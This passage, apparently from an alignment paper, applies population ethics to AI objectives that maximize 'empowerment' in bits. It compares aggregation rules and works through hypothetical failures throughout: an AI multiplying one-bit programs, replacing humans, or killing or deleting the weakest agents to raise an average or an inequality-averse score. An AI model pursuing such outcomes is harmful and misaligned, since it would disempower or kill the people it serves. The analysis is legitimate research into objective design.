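Hong tries to prevent this with a principle that populations containing different groups are incomparable. Without the principle, a society could make the world better by slightly oppressing bald people so that they became a separate group. The principle implies that creating a group never makes the world better, but Hong admits that it also implies that doing so never makes the world worse. An AI deciding whether to create a group would need another rule.

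Hong also argues that we could not put each new super-beneficiary in its own group, because society would have to treat every group completely differently. This seems right for a human society with millions of digital residents. But an AI that designed both the minds and their surroundings could give each group a separate language, legal system and share of resources.

### The case for welcoming digital minds

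On many moral views, a large population of digital minds would be one of the best things that could happen. Someone might think that creating good lives makes the world better and that digital minds could have excellent lives. Shulman and Bostrom see why that person would regard a failure to create such minds as an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the future's potential value. They also discuss the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If that is right, a digital mind matters as much as a human with the same functions and experience, no matter how many other digital minds there are.

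The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have reason not to create beings with such strong claims, because we would then owe them resources that we need ourselves. One could support this with the view that morality requires us to make people happy but doesn't require us to create more happy people. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A weaker version, which gives existing people some extra weight, would let us welcome digital minds and still set aside resources for humans.

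It is uncertain how good the lives of digital minds would be. Participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad leaned slightly towards expecting them to have positive welfare overall, but 20 per cent expected it to be negative. The optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, partly because happy ones could be more productive. The pessimists worried about exploitation, suffering during training and a lack of legal protection.

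The case for creating large numbers of digital minds therefore depends on whether they would have good lives. Total empowerment does not measure this, so even someone who cared only about digital minds would have reason to reject maximizing it.

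## The total view in population ethics and its puzzles, applied to empowerment

The total view ranks outcomes by how much welfare they contain, no matter whose it is. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, calculate the total as the number of individuals multiplied by their average welfare, so 100 people at level 10 are as good as 200 people at level 5. If bits of control replace welfare, the same formula gives total empowerment. Philosophers have argued about the total view for decades. Many of their arguments also apply to total empowerment, but others depend on what welfare is and fail when control replaces it.

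### From lives barely worth living to one-bit agents

In 1984, Parfit originally stated the Repugnant Conclusion as the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, one can imagine a much larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The total view implies this because any positive amount of welfare per person, multiplied by enough people, exceeds any fixed total.

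The same thing happens with bits of empowerment. If 8 billion people have 40 bits each, their total is 320 billion bits. Any population of more than 320 billion agents with 1 bit each has a higher total, although each of those agents can only choose between two outcomes. The logarithm makes this worse, because squaring the number of outcomes each person can choose among would only double their bits to 80. Slightly more than 640 billion one-bit agents would still have a higher total.

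Making total empowerment only one of an AI's aims would not avoid this problem. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out that the Repugnant Conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal. Similarly, whenever two outcomes were equally good by the AI's other aims, it would choose the one with more total bits of empowerment.

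### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox reaches the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view. It starts with a world A in which everyone is very well off. World A+ contains the same people at the same level, plus a second group of equal size whose lives are less good but still worth living. The newcomers harm nobody, so A+ does not seem worse than A. World B has as many people as A+, all equally well off at a level slightly above the average in A+. It has more total welfare than A+ and distributes it more equally, so it seems better. If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A. Repeating the argument leads to ever larger populations with less welfare per person, and eventually to a world Z in which lives are barely worth living.

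Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) shortens this to two comparisons and also gives the original people a small benefit, so they have no complaint about the newcomers. Huemer's numbers are levels of welfare, but the argument works equally well if they are bits of empowerment.

| World | Population | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same people at 101, and 99 million new people at 1 | 200 million |
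| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

Huemer argues that A+ is better than A because everyone who would exist in either world would prefer A+ out of self-interest. The original million gain a unit of welfare, and the newcomers would rather have a slightly good life than none. This reasoning is much weaker when applied to control. A newcomer with 1 bit might be the prisoner who can only switch a lamp on or off, and she may wish that she had never existed. Or the newcomer might be a program that writes to a register and has no self-interest. If all the newcomers are programs, A+ can still seem better than A, but only because each of the original people has gained 1 bit.

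Z seems better than A+ because it has a higher total, a higher average and more equality. If the newcomers are people, equality of control is at least as attractive as equality of welfare, since a million people with 101 bits each could easily dominate 99 million with 1 bit each. If the newcomers are programs, the case for Z fails. Going from A+ to Z would take 98 bits from every person, leaving each able to choose among only eight outcomes, so that each program could write any of eight numbers instead of two. Such programs have no claim to equal treatment, and nobody else would gain.

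The argument therefore works for control only if the newcomers have lives worth living and a claim to equality. If an AI added people like that, the paradox would be about as hard to resolve as the original. But adding them would seem harmless because their lives are good, and a measure in bits doesn't capture how good anyone's life is.

The paradox also assumes that "better than" is transitive, so that if Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, reject this assumption. Huemer replies that someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original option and less money. An AI with such preferences could use up its 1,000 units in the same way. Total empowerment avoids this problem because it ranks outcomes by a single number, and "greater than"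 is transitive for numbers.

### Where the analogy fails

Empowerment never falls below 0, so it has no counterpart to a life not worth living. Ten happy people with 6.64 bits each have a total of 66.4 bits. If 67 prisoners in constant pain can each switch one lamp on or off, they have 1 bit each and a higher total of 67 bits. The total view, which sums welfare, would instead rank any population of happy people above any population made up entirely of people in torment.

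The total view allows good lives to compensate for terrible ones. This leads to what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which a population with many lives of torment and enough lives barely worth living is better than one in which everyone is very well off. Knutsson (2024), who rejects the total view, considers this a stronger objection than the original Repugnant Conclusion and thinks philosophers discuss it too little. If we sum empowerment in bits instead, no good lives are needed to compensate, because someone in torment who can flip a switch already raises the total.

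A one-bit agent also need not have a life. Defenders of the total view often say that people hear "barely worth living" and wrongly imagine a bad life. Chappell and colleagues write in *Population Ethics* that a person with such a life has reason to be glad that she exists, but we cannot say the same of a program that sets one binary digit.

Someone who accepts the total view can reject total empowerment. Huemer compares worlds only by their welfare and sets aside values such as freedom, justice and knowledge. A utilitarian values control when it makes lives better. If an AI replaced 8 billion happy people with a trillion one-bit programs, total empowerment would more than triple, but a utilitarian would count the loss of all human welfare. Even someone who values freedom for its own sake may want people to be free without wanting to maximize the total amount of freedom.

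### Making people happy and making happy people

The main reason for denying that new agents add value goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson, whose 1967 article some regard as the beginning of population ethics. Narveson argued that classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, meaning that if a person exists, she should be as happy as possible. This gives no reason to create anyone. Narveson put the idea in a slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." "Empower everyone" can be read in the same way, as meaning that if someone exists, she should have as much control as possible. An AI with this aim would not advance it by adding people.

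Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, defends a more precise version called the procreation asymmetry. It holds that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would foreseeably not be worth living, but that the fact that a person's life would be worth living is not by itself a reason to create her. Frick quotes John Broome, who still finds this intuition attractive after arguing against it for almost fifteen years. Broome observes that when we judge the value of safer roads, we routinely ignore the descendants of the people saved, even though the descendants' combined welfare is usually far greater than that of the people saved. An AI that maximized total empowerment would have to count the descendants. Other things being equal, it would put far more effort into saving a young woman who will have children than one who won't.

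Only half of the asymmetry applies to control. A designer can say that an agent's future control is no reason to create it, but even a complete lack of control would not be a reason against creating it. The AI would therefore need some measure of welfare to count creating the prisoner as bad.

Frick explains the asymmetry by comparing procreation to making a promise. We have reason not to make a promise we won't be able to keep, but no reason to make one just because we could keep it. We have reason to keep a promise only once we have made it to someone. Frick argues that reasons to benefit a person likewise depend on her existing. Her welfare matters because she matters, and she matters because of properties such as her ability to have reasons and choose ends. Someone who never exists has no properties, so if we do not create her, her missing happiness is not a moral concern.

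If value is something to promote, then a reason to increase it among existing individuals is also a reason to create new individuals who have it. Frick thinks this view is even less plausible for other values than for welfare. If justice worked this way, its demands would be limitless, because we could always create more people who treat one another justly. Likewise, we have strong reasons to make people free, but these do not require us to create new people so that they can be free. Control is much closer to freedom than to pleasure, so many people who think that adding happy individuals makes the world better could still deny that adding empowered ones does. Frick's account also gives a reason not to count the register programs at all. If control matters because the agent who has it matters, then a program's control does not matter unless the program itself matters morally.

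Frick anticipates two challenges. The first is to explain why happiness is not a reason for creating someone if misery is a reason against it. This challenge does not arise for control alone, because control cannot be negative and so has no counterpart to misery. The second is that saving someone's life benefits her, so giving someone a good life seems to benefit her too. Frick accepts that existence can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for her, and the same point applies to control. A child who grows up able to shape her own life may be glad of that ability, and anyone who thinks it gave nobody a reason to create her has to explain why.

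### The non-identity problem

Suppose an AI can help a couple have a child this year who will have 3 bits of control, or a different child next year who will have 10. Both children would have good lives, but the later child's would be better because she would have more control, and the parents would be no worse off for waiting. Almost everyone would say they should wait. But if they don't, the earlier child has no complaint, because she would never have existed if they had waited. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

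A rule that ignores newcomers' control gives the wrong answer here. If the AI counted only people who are alive now, or only people who will exist whatever it does, neither child would count and it would have no reason to recommend waiting. Counting everyone who will actually exist, given the AI's choice, would not help either, because the later child's control would count only if the couple waited. This rule would also justify whichever choice the AI made about creating an agent, since the agent's bits would count if the AI created it and no agent would lack anything if it did not. Frick objects that the rightness of an action should not depend on whether one performs it.

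*Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020) offers an account meant to handle both problems. It holds that we have a reason to ensure that if we create someone, her life goes well. We satisfy this standard by creating nobody or by creating someone happy, and violate it by creating someone miserable. If we do create someone, we should choose the option that best meets the standard, which in the example means waiting.

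Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but argue that it relies on a further, unexplained asymmetry. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick confuses reasons directed at individuals with reasons conditional on those individuals existing. One could want to benefit people for their own sake and still count a good life as a benefit.

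Chappell and colleagues raise a related problem about whole generations. On the simplest version of the asymmetry, a future in which everyone has a wonderful life is no better than one in which different people have lives that are barely good. An AI that gave no weight to newcomers' control would be indifferent between a distant future in which each person has 40 bits of empowerment and one in which each has 1 bit. It would not multiply agents, but it would have no reason to leave later generations any power.

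An AI could instead compare newcomers with each other, without counting their control as a reason to create them. This works when the same number of people will be born either way. But as the philosopher Elliott Thornley notes, the asymmetry does not settle what to do when we can create more than one person, or when a new person would help or harm existing people. With 1,000 units to distribute, the AI faces both problems, since it can create one agent or hundreds, and each takes resources from the original ten.

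In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer distinguishes reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only permit it. The suffering in a future life can require us not to create it, while its happiness can only make creating it permissible. If a new agent's control were only a permitting reason, an AI could help a couple who wanted a child but would have no reason to persuade a couple who didn't. That seems close to what most people would want, but it is not yet an objective an AI could maximize, because a single score cannot represent a reason that can justify an act without ever favouring it.

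### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer argues that the intuition against it is unreliable for several reasons. We imagine living in each world and prefer the one in which we would be happier, ignoring how many people each world contains. We cannot picture the difference between a million and a billion. We also underestimate how small amounts accumulate. If a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick could be folded in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. We may also mistake slightly good lives for slightly bad ones.

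Parfit (2016) replied that we don't need to imagine a very large number to understand the belief that no number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones. But near the end of his life, he called some of his earlier reasoning about the Repugnant Conclusion a mistake, because an implausible conclusion is not enough reason to reject a strong argument.

Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) quote that admission in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement by 29 authors, most of them philosophers and economists. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics, and that other properties of a theory matter and may prove decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion, the total view or any population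 policy, and they disagree about why avoiding the conclusion is unnecessary. Some distrust the intuition that it is repugnant, while others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the conclusion to be well defined. Others note that following such a theory may never mean doing anything repugnant in practice, because the enormous population may never be possible.

Spears (2021), a coauthor, summarized the statement, and a reader commented that the statement contained little argument and put social pressure on those who disagreed. Spears replied that it took a substantive position. The statement is still useful evidence that many specialists do not treat the Repugnant Conclusion as refuting the total view.

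The defense of the repugnant conclusion offers less support for total empowerment. Our difficulty with large numbers might distort our view of one-bit agents too, but we are at least as likely to overrate them by imagining them as people. Channel capacity also has a clear zero, so the version in bits can't be dismissed as ill defined. The larger population is easy to create, since the memory of three laptops could hold the digits of that many one-bit programs. An AI that counted such programs could therefore reach the repugnant outcome on existing hardware, whereas the welfare version may remain a thought experiment.

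### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Philosophers have looked for a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without implying anything worse. Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy a certain set of attractive conditions. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) presents the simplest of these theorems, which has four conditions. Huemer's worlds can illustrate it if we add a world Y, in which 100 million people are all at level 2.

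| Condition | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance Addition | Making everyone better off and adding lives with positive welfare does not make a population worse | A+ is no worse than A |
| Inequality Aversion | For any group at a high level, there is a larger group at a low level such that putting both groups at a given level in between would be at least as good | Y is at least as good as A+ |
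| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, the first is better | Z is better than Y |
| Quality | Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare | A is at least as good as Z |

The first three rows together imply that Z is better than A, which contradicts the last row. The numbers do not matter, because the group of newcomers can be as large as Inequality Aversion requires. Every complete ranking therefore violates at least one condition. The total view violates Quality, and ranking by average welfare violates Dominance Addition.

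All four conditions concern only positive welfare, so the theorem applies in full to a measure that cannot fall below zero. If the AI counts programs or miserable prisoners, a designer can reject Inequality Aversion or Dominance Addition for the same reasons that Huemer's comparisons failed. Those reasons no longer apply if the AI counts only people with good lives, and the conditions again contradict each other, so a better test of agency cannot solve this problem.

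Eckersley also lists six conclusions from another of Arrhenius's theorems, at least one of which every complete ranking must imply. Four of them can arise for control:

- the Repugnant Conclusion;
- preferring a population of the same size with a lower total, a lower average and less equality;
- preferring a population of the same size in which everyone has less;
- considering it bad to add one group but better to add a larger group that is worse off.

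Summing agents' empowerment in bits implies the Repugnant Conclusion but not the Sadistic Conclusion or Extreme Priority, which both require negative scores. In the Sadistic Conclusion, adding a few tortured people is better than adding many people with positive welfare. In Extreme Priority, no number of people gaining very good lives can compensate for one person falling slightly below zero. Channel capacity avoids both only because it doesn't measure suffering, so even a tortured person's score can't be negative.

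Knutsson's review of Arrhenius's six theorems finds the same division. The first two assume only that positive welfare exists, while the other four assume that gains to people who are already doing well can outweigh someone else's negative welfare. Knutsson rejects both assumptions, so none of the theorems is a problem for his view that an empty population is best. Someone who wanted to make a similar reply about control couldn't deny that people have positive amounts of it. They would have to say that control is never worth adding, even for existing people, or that it is worth adding only for them.

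### Leaving some comparisons undecided

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objectives that rank every pair of outcomes. Such systems include autonomous weapons and software that divides money and doctors' time among patients. Learning the objective from human feedback would not avoid the theorems, because a learned function that scores every outcome still ranks them all. Combining several aims would not avoid them either. If a designer chose weights for total and average welfare that suited today's population, a technology that allowed a much larger population could make the average almost irrelevant. The designer could instead accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as Huemer does, but Eckersley considers this irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which to accept.

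Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective. One way is a partial ordering, in which one outcome can be better than, worse than or equal to another, or the comparison can be left undecided. Eckersley proves that leaving just one of the conflicting conditions undecided is never enough. Suppose an AI follows the first three conditions in the table and leaves only the comparison between A and Z undecided. Those three conditions imply that Z is better than A, which decides the comparison. The AI must also leave another comparison undecided, such as whether A+ is worse than A. It can then hold that Z is better than A+ without ranking either against A.

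The other way is to give each comparison a probability, such as 70 per cent that one outcome is better and 30 per cent that the other is. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a quarter or more. In general, if n conditions form a circle, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

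The hardest problem is how such a system should act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat undecided options as equally good, or do research that might settle the matter, but admits that none of these is ideal. If the system can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could take the likeliest one when its lead is large enough and otherwise ask. A 70–30 split is a lead of 40 percentage points, so the system would act if the required lead were 30 points and ask if it were 50.

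Treating undecided options as equally good is risky for an AI that can create agents. It could move from A to A+, because that comparison is undecided, then to Y, which is at least as good as A+, and then to Z, which is better than Y. These three steps would reduce the original people's empowerment from 100 bits to 3, even though the AI never judged Z better than A. Doing nothing when a comparison is undecided would prevent this, but it favours whatever population already exists, so an AI that started in Z would stay there. Asking people has a similar bias, which most of them would probably consider an advantage, because only those who already exist can answer.

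Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will disempower only those who threaten a wide range of aims. Neither conjecture has been proved. Even an AI that maximizes total empowerment fits the first, since it could replace humans with agents that need less upkeep. Uncertainty would restrain that AI only if the rankings it considered differed on whether to create agents. If it were unsure only whether control grows with the logarithm or the square root of resources, it would still increase the population from the original ten people to hundreds.

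## Averages, thresholds and inequality-averse totals

A designer who rejects the sum can still compare outcomes, because other formulas also combine many agents' empowerment into one score. The table applies seven aggregation rules to the 1,000 units. Under the same assumptions as before, each of N agents has E = log2(1,000 / N) bits.

| Rule | Score | Best number of agents | Bits each | Total bits |
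|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | N · E | 368 | 1.44 | 531 |
| Sum of square roots | N · √E | 607 | 0.72 | 437 |
| Critical level of 1 bit | N · (E − 1) | 184 | 2.44 | 449 |
| Critical level of 3 bits | N · (E − 3) | 46 | 4.44 | 204 |
| Variable value | E · N / (N + 10) | 26 | 5.27 | 137 |
| Average | E | 1 | 9.97 | 10 |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule | E − log2 N | 1 | 9.97 | 10 |

With a fixed population of ten people, the best choice under all seven rules is to give each person 100 units. The rules lead to different choices only when the AI can change the number of agents.

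The sum of square roots is a prioritarian rule. An agent's first bit of empowerment counts for more than its tenth, so the AI spreads resources even more thinly than it would under a plain sum.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) describes favouring equality by subtracting a penalty from the total. One version multiplies the average gap between pairs of individuals by the size of the population and subtracts some fraction of the result. Suppose ten people have 6.64 bits each and the AI could use spare resources to add ten one-bit agents. The sum would rise from 66.4 to 76.4, but with a fraction of one quarter the penalty would be 14.1, so the score would fall to 62.3. However, the AI could avoid the penalty by giving everyone the same number of bits, and the best population would then be 368 again.

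Variable value rules multiply the average by a factor that grows with the population but levels off. They behave like the sum in small populations and like the average in large ones. The factor in the table, N / (N + 10), is an arbitrary choice. With this factor, the AI would still add 16 agents to the original ten.

### The average

A newcomer raises average empowerment only if her own empowerment exceeds the existing average by more than the total the others lose in supporting her. In the example, an eleventh person lowers the average from 6.64 bits to 6.51, so an AI maximizing the average would not create her. But it could raise the average to 6.80 bits by removing one of the ten, since the remaining nine would each have a larger share of the 1,000 units. Each further removal would raise the average again, until one person had all 1,000 units.

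The average rises if someone with little control disappears, even when nobody else receives that person's resources. If nine people have 6.64 bits and a bedridden tenth person has 2, the average is 6.18. It would rise to 6.64 if she were cured or if she died. If the cure took more resources than killing her, the AI would have a reason to kill her.

The average also rewards creating very powerful machines. Suppose 8 billion people have 40 bits of empowerment each, and the AI creates one program that controls all 128 billion bits of a laptop's memory. Average empowerment rises from 40 bits to 56, although no person can do anything new. Two billion programs with 64 bits each would use the same memory but raise the average only to 44.8. An AI maximizing the average would therefore build the one large program, although both options give the same total.

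*Population Ethics* adds that the average favours a tiny population whose members are slightly better off over an enormous one. One agent with 40.1 bits would score higher than 8 billion people with 40 bits each.

### Critical levels

Under a critical-level rule, only agents above the level add to the score, and agents below it reduce the score. With a critical level of 3 bits, the prisoner with one lamp contributes −2, so the AI would not create her. It would still add 36 agents to the original ten, because agents with 4.44 bits contribute 1.44 each.

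In this example, the score is highest with 368 / 2^c agents, where c is the critical level in bits, so each extra bit halves the best population. Each agent then has c + 1.44 bits. Ten people is the best population only when c is about 5.2. At 6 bits the best population is six, so the AI would raise the score by removing four of the ten. Above 9.97 bits, even one agent with all the resources lowers the score, so the AI would score highest by leaving nobody.

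A designer would therefore have to choose the critical level fairly precisely, and the right level depends on how the AI measures control. The person who made one choice every waking second had 21 million bits over a year, and a critical level of 3 bits would exclude almost nothing on that scale. If the AI looked only a few seconds ahead, a level suited to a year would exclude everyone.

The AI would still gain by creating programs that exceed the critical level. A program with a 64-bit register contributes 61 bits above a critical level of 3. If the designer raised the level to 100, the AI could give each program two registers. It could also merge programs, because the level is subtracted once per program. With a critical level of 3, a laptop full of separate 64-bit programs would score 122 billion, and a single program with all the memory would score 128 billion. A critical level can therefore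 reduce the number of machines without reducing the share of resources that goes to them.

A critical range replaces the single critical level with a lower and an upper one. *Population Ethics* explains that adding someone above the range makes the outcome better, adding someone below it makes the outcome worse, and adding someone inside it leaves the two outcomes incomparable. One way to apply this is to call an outcome better only if it is better at every critical level in the range. With a range from 0 to 3 bits, growing from 10 agents to 46 is an improvement at every level. Growing from 46 to 368 is an improvement at a level of 0 but a loss at a level of 3, so those two outcomes are incomparable. The range would stop the AI from regarding a crowd of weak agents as better, but it would still let the AI more than quadruple the original population.

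Applied to welfare, both averages and critical levels imply the Sadistic Conclusion. A version of it also applies to control, even without negative scores. With a critical level of 3 bits, adding one powerless person lowers the total by 3 points, while adding four people with 2 bits each lowers it by 4. The average has the same defect at much higher levels of control. If ten people have 10 bits each, a powerless newcomer lowers the average to 9.1, and ten newcomers with 8 bits each lower it to 9.0.

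### An average that already includes many simple agents

The average favours one agent where the sum favours 368, but Tarsney and Thomas show that this contrast can vanish in a large world. Their result depends on the background population, which is roughly the individuals who will exist whatever we choose, and more exactly the number of individuals at each level of welfare that all the available options have in common. They prove that if the background population is large enough, ranking outcomes by the average agrees with a critical-level rule whose critical level is the background's average.

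A little algebra explains the result. Suppose B background agents have b bits each on average, and the AI's choice determines N further agents with T bits in total. The average over everyone is

(T + B · b) / (N + B) = b + (T − N · b) / (N + B)

The numerator of the last fraction, T − N · b, is the score that the N agents would have under a critical level of b. If B is much larger than any N the AI could choose, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the AI chooses the option with the highest numerator.

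For two options X and Y, with V for the critical-level score and n for the number of agents in each, the proof also gives the size at which the rules must agree. If V(X) is higher than V(Y), the average ranks X higher too whenever

B > [ n(X) · V(Y) − n(Y) · V(X) ] / [ V(X) − V(Y) ]

Let X be 1,000 agents with 1 bit each and Y ten people with 40 bits each, and let the background agents have no control. The critical level is then 0, and V is the ordinary total, which is 1,000 for X and 400 for Y. The formula gives 390,000 / 600, or 650. Without background agents, the average ranks Y far above X, but with more than 650 of them it ranks X higher.

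The next table shows the same effect in the 1,000-unit example. The background agents have 1 bit each and use none of the 1,000 units. The AI maximizes the average over them and the agents it supports.

| One-bit agents in the background | Best number of agents to support | Bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.97 |
| 10 | 21 | 5.57 |
| 100 | 81 | 3.63 |
| 1,000 | 157 | 2.67 |
| 1 million | 184 | 2.44 |

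The population in the last row matches the best population under a critical level of 1 bit. If the background agents had 0 bits instead, the best number would approach 368, the same as under the sum.

How much this matters depends on the test of agency. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) conservatively estimate that at least 10 trillion fish are alive today. If an AI averages over 8 billion people with 40 bits each, a newcomer who takes nothing from the others needs more than 40 bits to raise the average. If it also counts 10 trillion fish with, say, 2 bits each, the average falls to 2.03 bits, and almost any additional animal or program would raise it. A designer who included fish out of concern for animals would therefore have made the average rise with almost every new agent, much as a sum does.

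The result holds only for agents the AI cannot or will not affect. If the AI could get rid of the fish, they would not be in the background, and removing them would raise the average from 2.03 to 40. An averaging AI therefore has an incentive to delete the simple agents it can reach and, if many remain that it can't reach, to create agents slightly more capable than those.

A large background population also changes how much an averaging AI would give up for the chance of a large future population. Tarsney and Thomas consider a choice between raising the welfare of 10 billion people alive now from 1 to 1.5 and raising the chance that 100 quadrillion future people will exist with a welfare of 2. They assume an initial survival chance of one in 2 and a background average of 0. Without a background population, the chance of survival must rise by one in 4 to justify giving up the improvement.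 With 10 trillion background individuals, an increase of one in 8,000 is enough, and with 100 quintillion, about one in 40 million. If welfare is read as bits of control, an averaging AI with a large background population could leave living people with a third less control for a minute increase in the chance of a vast new population.

Tarsney and Thomas also point out that someone could exploit this. They imagine that everyone in our galaxy maximizes average welfare and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy maximizes total welfare. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with almost neutral lives and send us proof. We would then have to include those animals in our average, which would make us act almost as if we cared about the total. The trick might not work if the universe already contains a large background population, because the new animals would hardly change its average.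 Exploiting an AI that maximizes average empowerment would take fewer resources. Anyone who wanted it to create more agents could run billions of nearly powerless programs where it could not delete them.

A designer might try to avoid this by telling the AI to average only over agents who will exist after its decision. Tarsney and Thomas show that this puts successive decision-makers in conflict, and their example also works with empowerment measured in bits. One AI can create either an agent with 1 bit, who will be gone before a second AI makes its choice, or an agent with no control, who will be alive after that choice. The second AI will then create either three agents with 6 bits each or one with 7.

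If the first AI creates the one-bit agent, the second sees only its own options and creates the single agent with 7 bits, so the first AI's average is 4. If the first creates the powerless agent, the second has to include it in its average and creates three agents to offset it, for an average of 4.5. The first AI therefore creates the powerless agent to influence its successor. Both AIs would have scored higher if the first had created the one-bit agent and the second had then created the three agents.

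### Heitzig and Potham's rule

The rule that Heitzig and Potham adopted in 2026 starts from the least powerful people. If I1, I2 and so on are the bits of power that each person has, the score is

P = −log2[ 2^(−ξ · I1) + 2^(−ξ · I2) + ... ]

where ξ, the Greek letter xi, is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule protects people with little power. Each term works as a penalty for someone's lack of power. With ξ = 1, a person with no power adds a penalty of 1, a person with 1 bit adds 1/2 and a person with 3 bits adds 1/8. The rule adds up the penalties, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign, so a smaller sum of penalties means a higher score.

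For a fixed group, Heitzig and Potham's rule favors sharing power, as they intended. Two people with 6 bits and 0 bits have the same total as two people with 3 bits each. But under the rule, the unequal pair has a penalty of 1.016 and a score of about −0.02, while the equal pair has a penalty of 1/4 and a score of 2, so an AI choosing between them would choose the equal pair.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from nine axioms. The first four require that the score depend only on individuals' power, that it not depend on who has which amount, that it rise whenever anyone's power rises, and that people whose power is the same in two situations not affect which situation scores higher. The fifth, Disempowerment Focus, requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave the score unchanged. Together, these five axioms imply that the AI must apply some increasing function f to each person's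 power, add up the results and possibly transform the sum.

The sixth axiom narrows down f by requiring that the ranking stay the same if everyone's ability to reach their goals shrinks by the same factor, for example because of a delay. Because power is a logarithm, this takes the same number of bits from everyone. Only three kinds of function meet this requirement: a straight line, which gives the plain sum; a curve that rises ever faster; and a curve that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling.

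Either of the next two axioms then leaves only the third kind. One requires the score to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, provided the first remains at least as powerful as the second. The other requires that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. The last axiom again requires power in unrelated parts of the world to add up, this time for a population of one, which fixes the logarithm outside the sum.

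The limit on trade-offs is most visible in what happens to someone's last bit. Suppose several people have 1 bit each, and the AI could take one person's bit in order to empower k of the others. Her penalty would rise from 2^(−ξ) to 1. Each of the others has a penalty of 2^(−ξ), so their combined penalty can fall by at most k · 2^(−ξ), even if they become all-powerful. No gain to them can justify the loss if

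k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, her last bit is protected against gains to only one other person. Two others could outweigh it if each went from 1 bit to slightly more than 2, or from two options to just over four. With ξ = 3, it is protected against gains to seven others, and protecting it against gains to 8 billion would take a ξ of about 33. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggested ξ = 1 as an example of a value that protects the last bit.

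The protection is much stronger when the other people are already powerful. If 8 billion people have 40 bits each and ξ = 1, their combined penalty is only about 0.007. Taking another person's only bit adds 0.5, so nothing the AI could do for the 8 billion would make up for it. Heitzig and Potham concede that this much inequality aversion may seem extreme, but defend it by arguing that each individual has certain minimal rights.

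### Why every newcomer lowers the score

When N people have the same power I, the penalties add up to N · 2^(−ξ · I), and the score simplifies to

P = ξ · I − log2 N

Each doubling of the population therefore lowers the total by one bit. With ξ = 1, everyone would need one more bit, or twice as many options, to make up for it.

Eight people with 3 bits each have a total penalty of 1 and a score of 0. If a ninth person with 3 bits joins without reducing anyone else's power, the penalty rises to 9/8 and the score falls to −0.17. If the ninth person has no power, the score falls to −1. Even a ninth person with 10 bits lowers the score by 0.0014.

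Two of the axioms imply that every new person lowers the score unless she makes others more powerful. One says that adding someone with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged, and the other says that reducing anyone's power lowers it. Adding a person with finite power has the same result as adding someone with unlimited power and then reducing that power to the finite amount, so it lowers the score. Nobody has unlimited power, so this applies to every newcomer.

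In the 1,000-unit example, the ten original people score 3.32, the 368 agents favoured by the sum score −7.08, and one agent with all 1,000 units scores 9.97. The single agent scores highest of the three whatever the value of ξ. The formula gives an infinite score to a world with nobody in it, because there are no penalties to add. An AI that could change the population would therefore have an incentive to reduce it, the reverse of its incentive under the sum.

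The AI would have reason to remove the weakest people first. In the group of nine with one powerless member, giving her 3 bits would raise the score from −1 to −0.17, and giving her 10 bits would raise it to −0.0014. Her disappearance would raise it to 0, which no amount of help could match. The average is less extreme here. Giving her 10 bits would raise it from 2.67 to 3.78, while her disappearance would raise it only to 3. This comparison assumes that a dead person drops out of the formula. If the AI kept counting her as a person with no power, her death would be among the worst possible outcomes.

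The score can still favor adding people who help others. With ξ = 1, a newcomer as powerful as everyone else in a large population is worth adding if she raises the others' total power by about 1.44 bits, spread evenly among them. A teacher or a doctor might easily do that. Under the sum, a newcomer with 3 bits is worth adding even if she reduces the others' total power by 2.9 bits.

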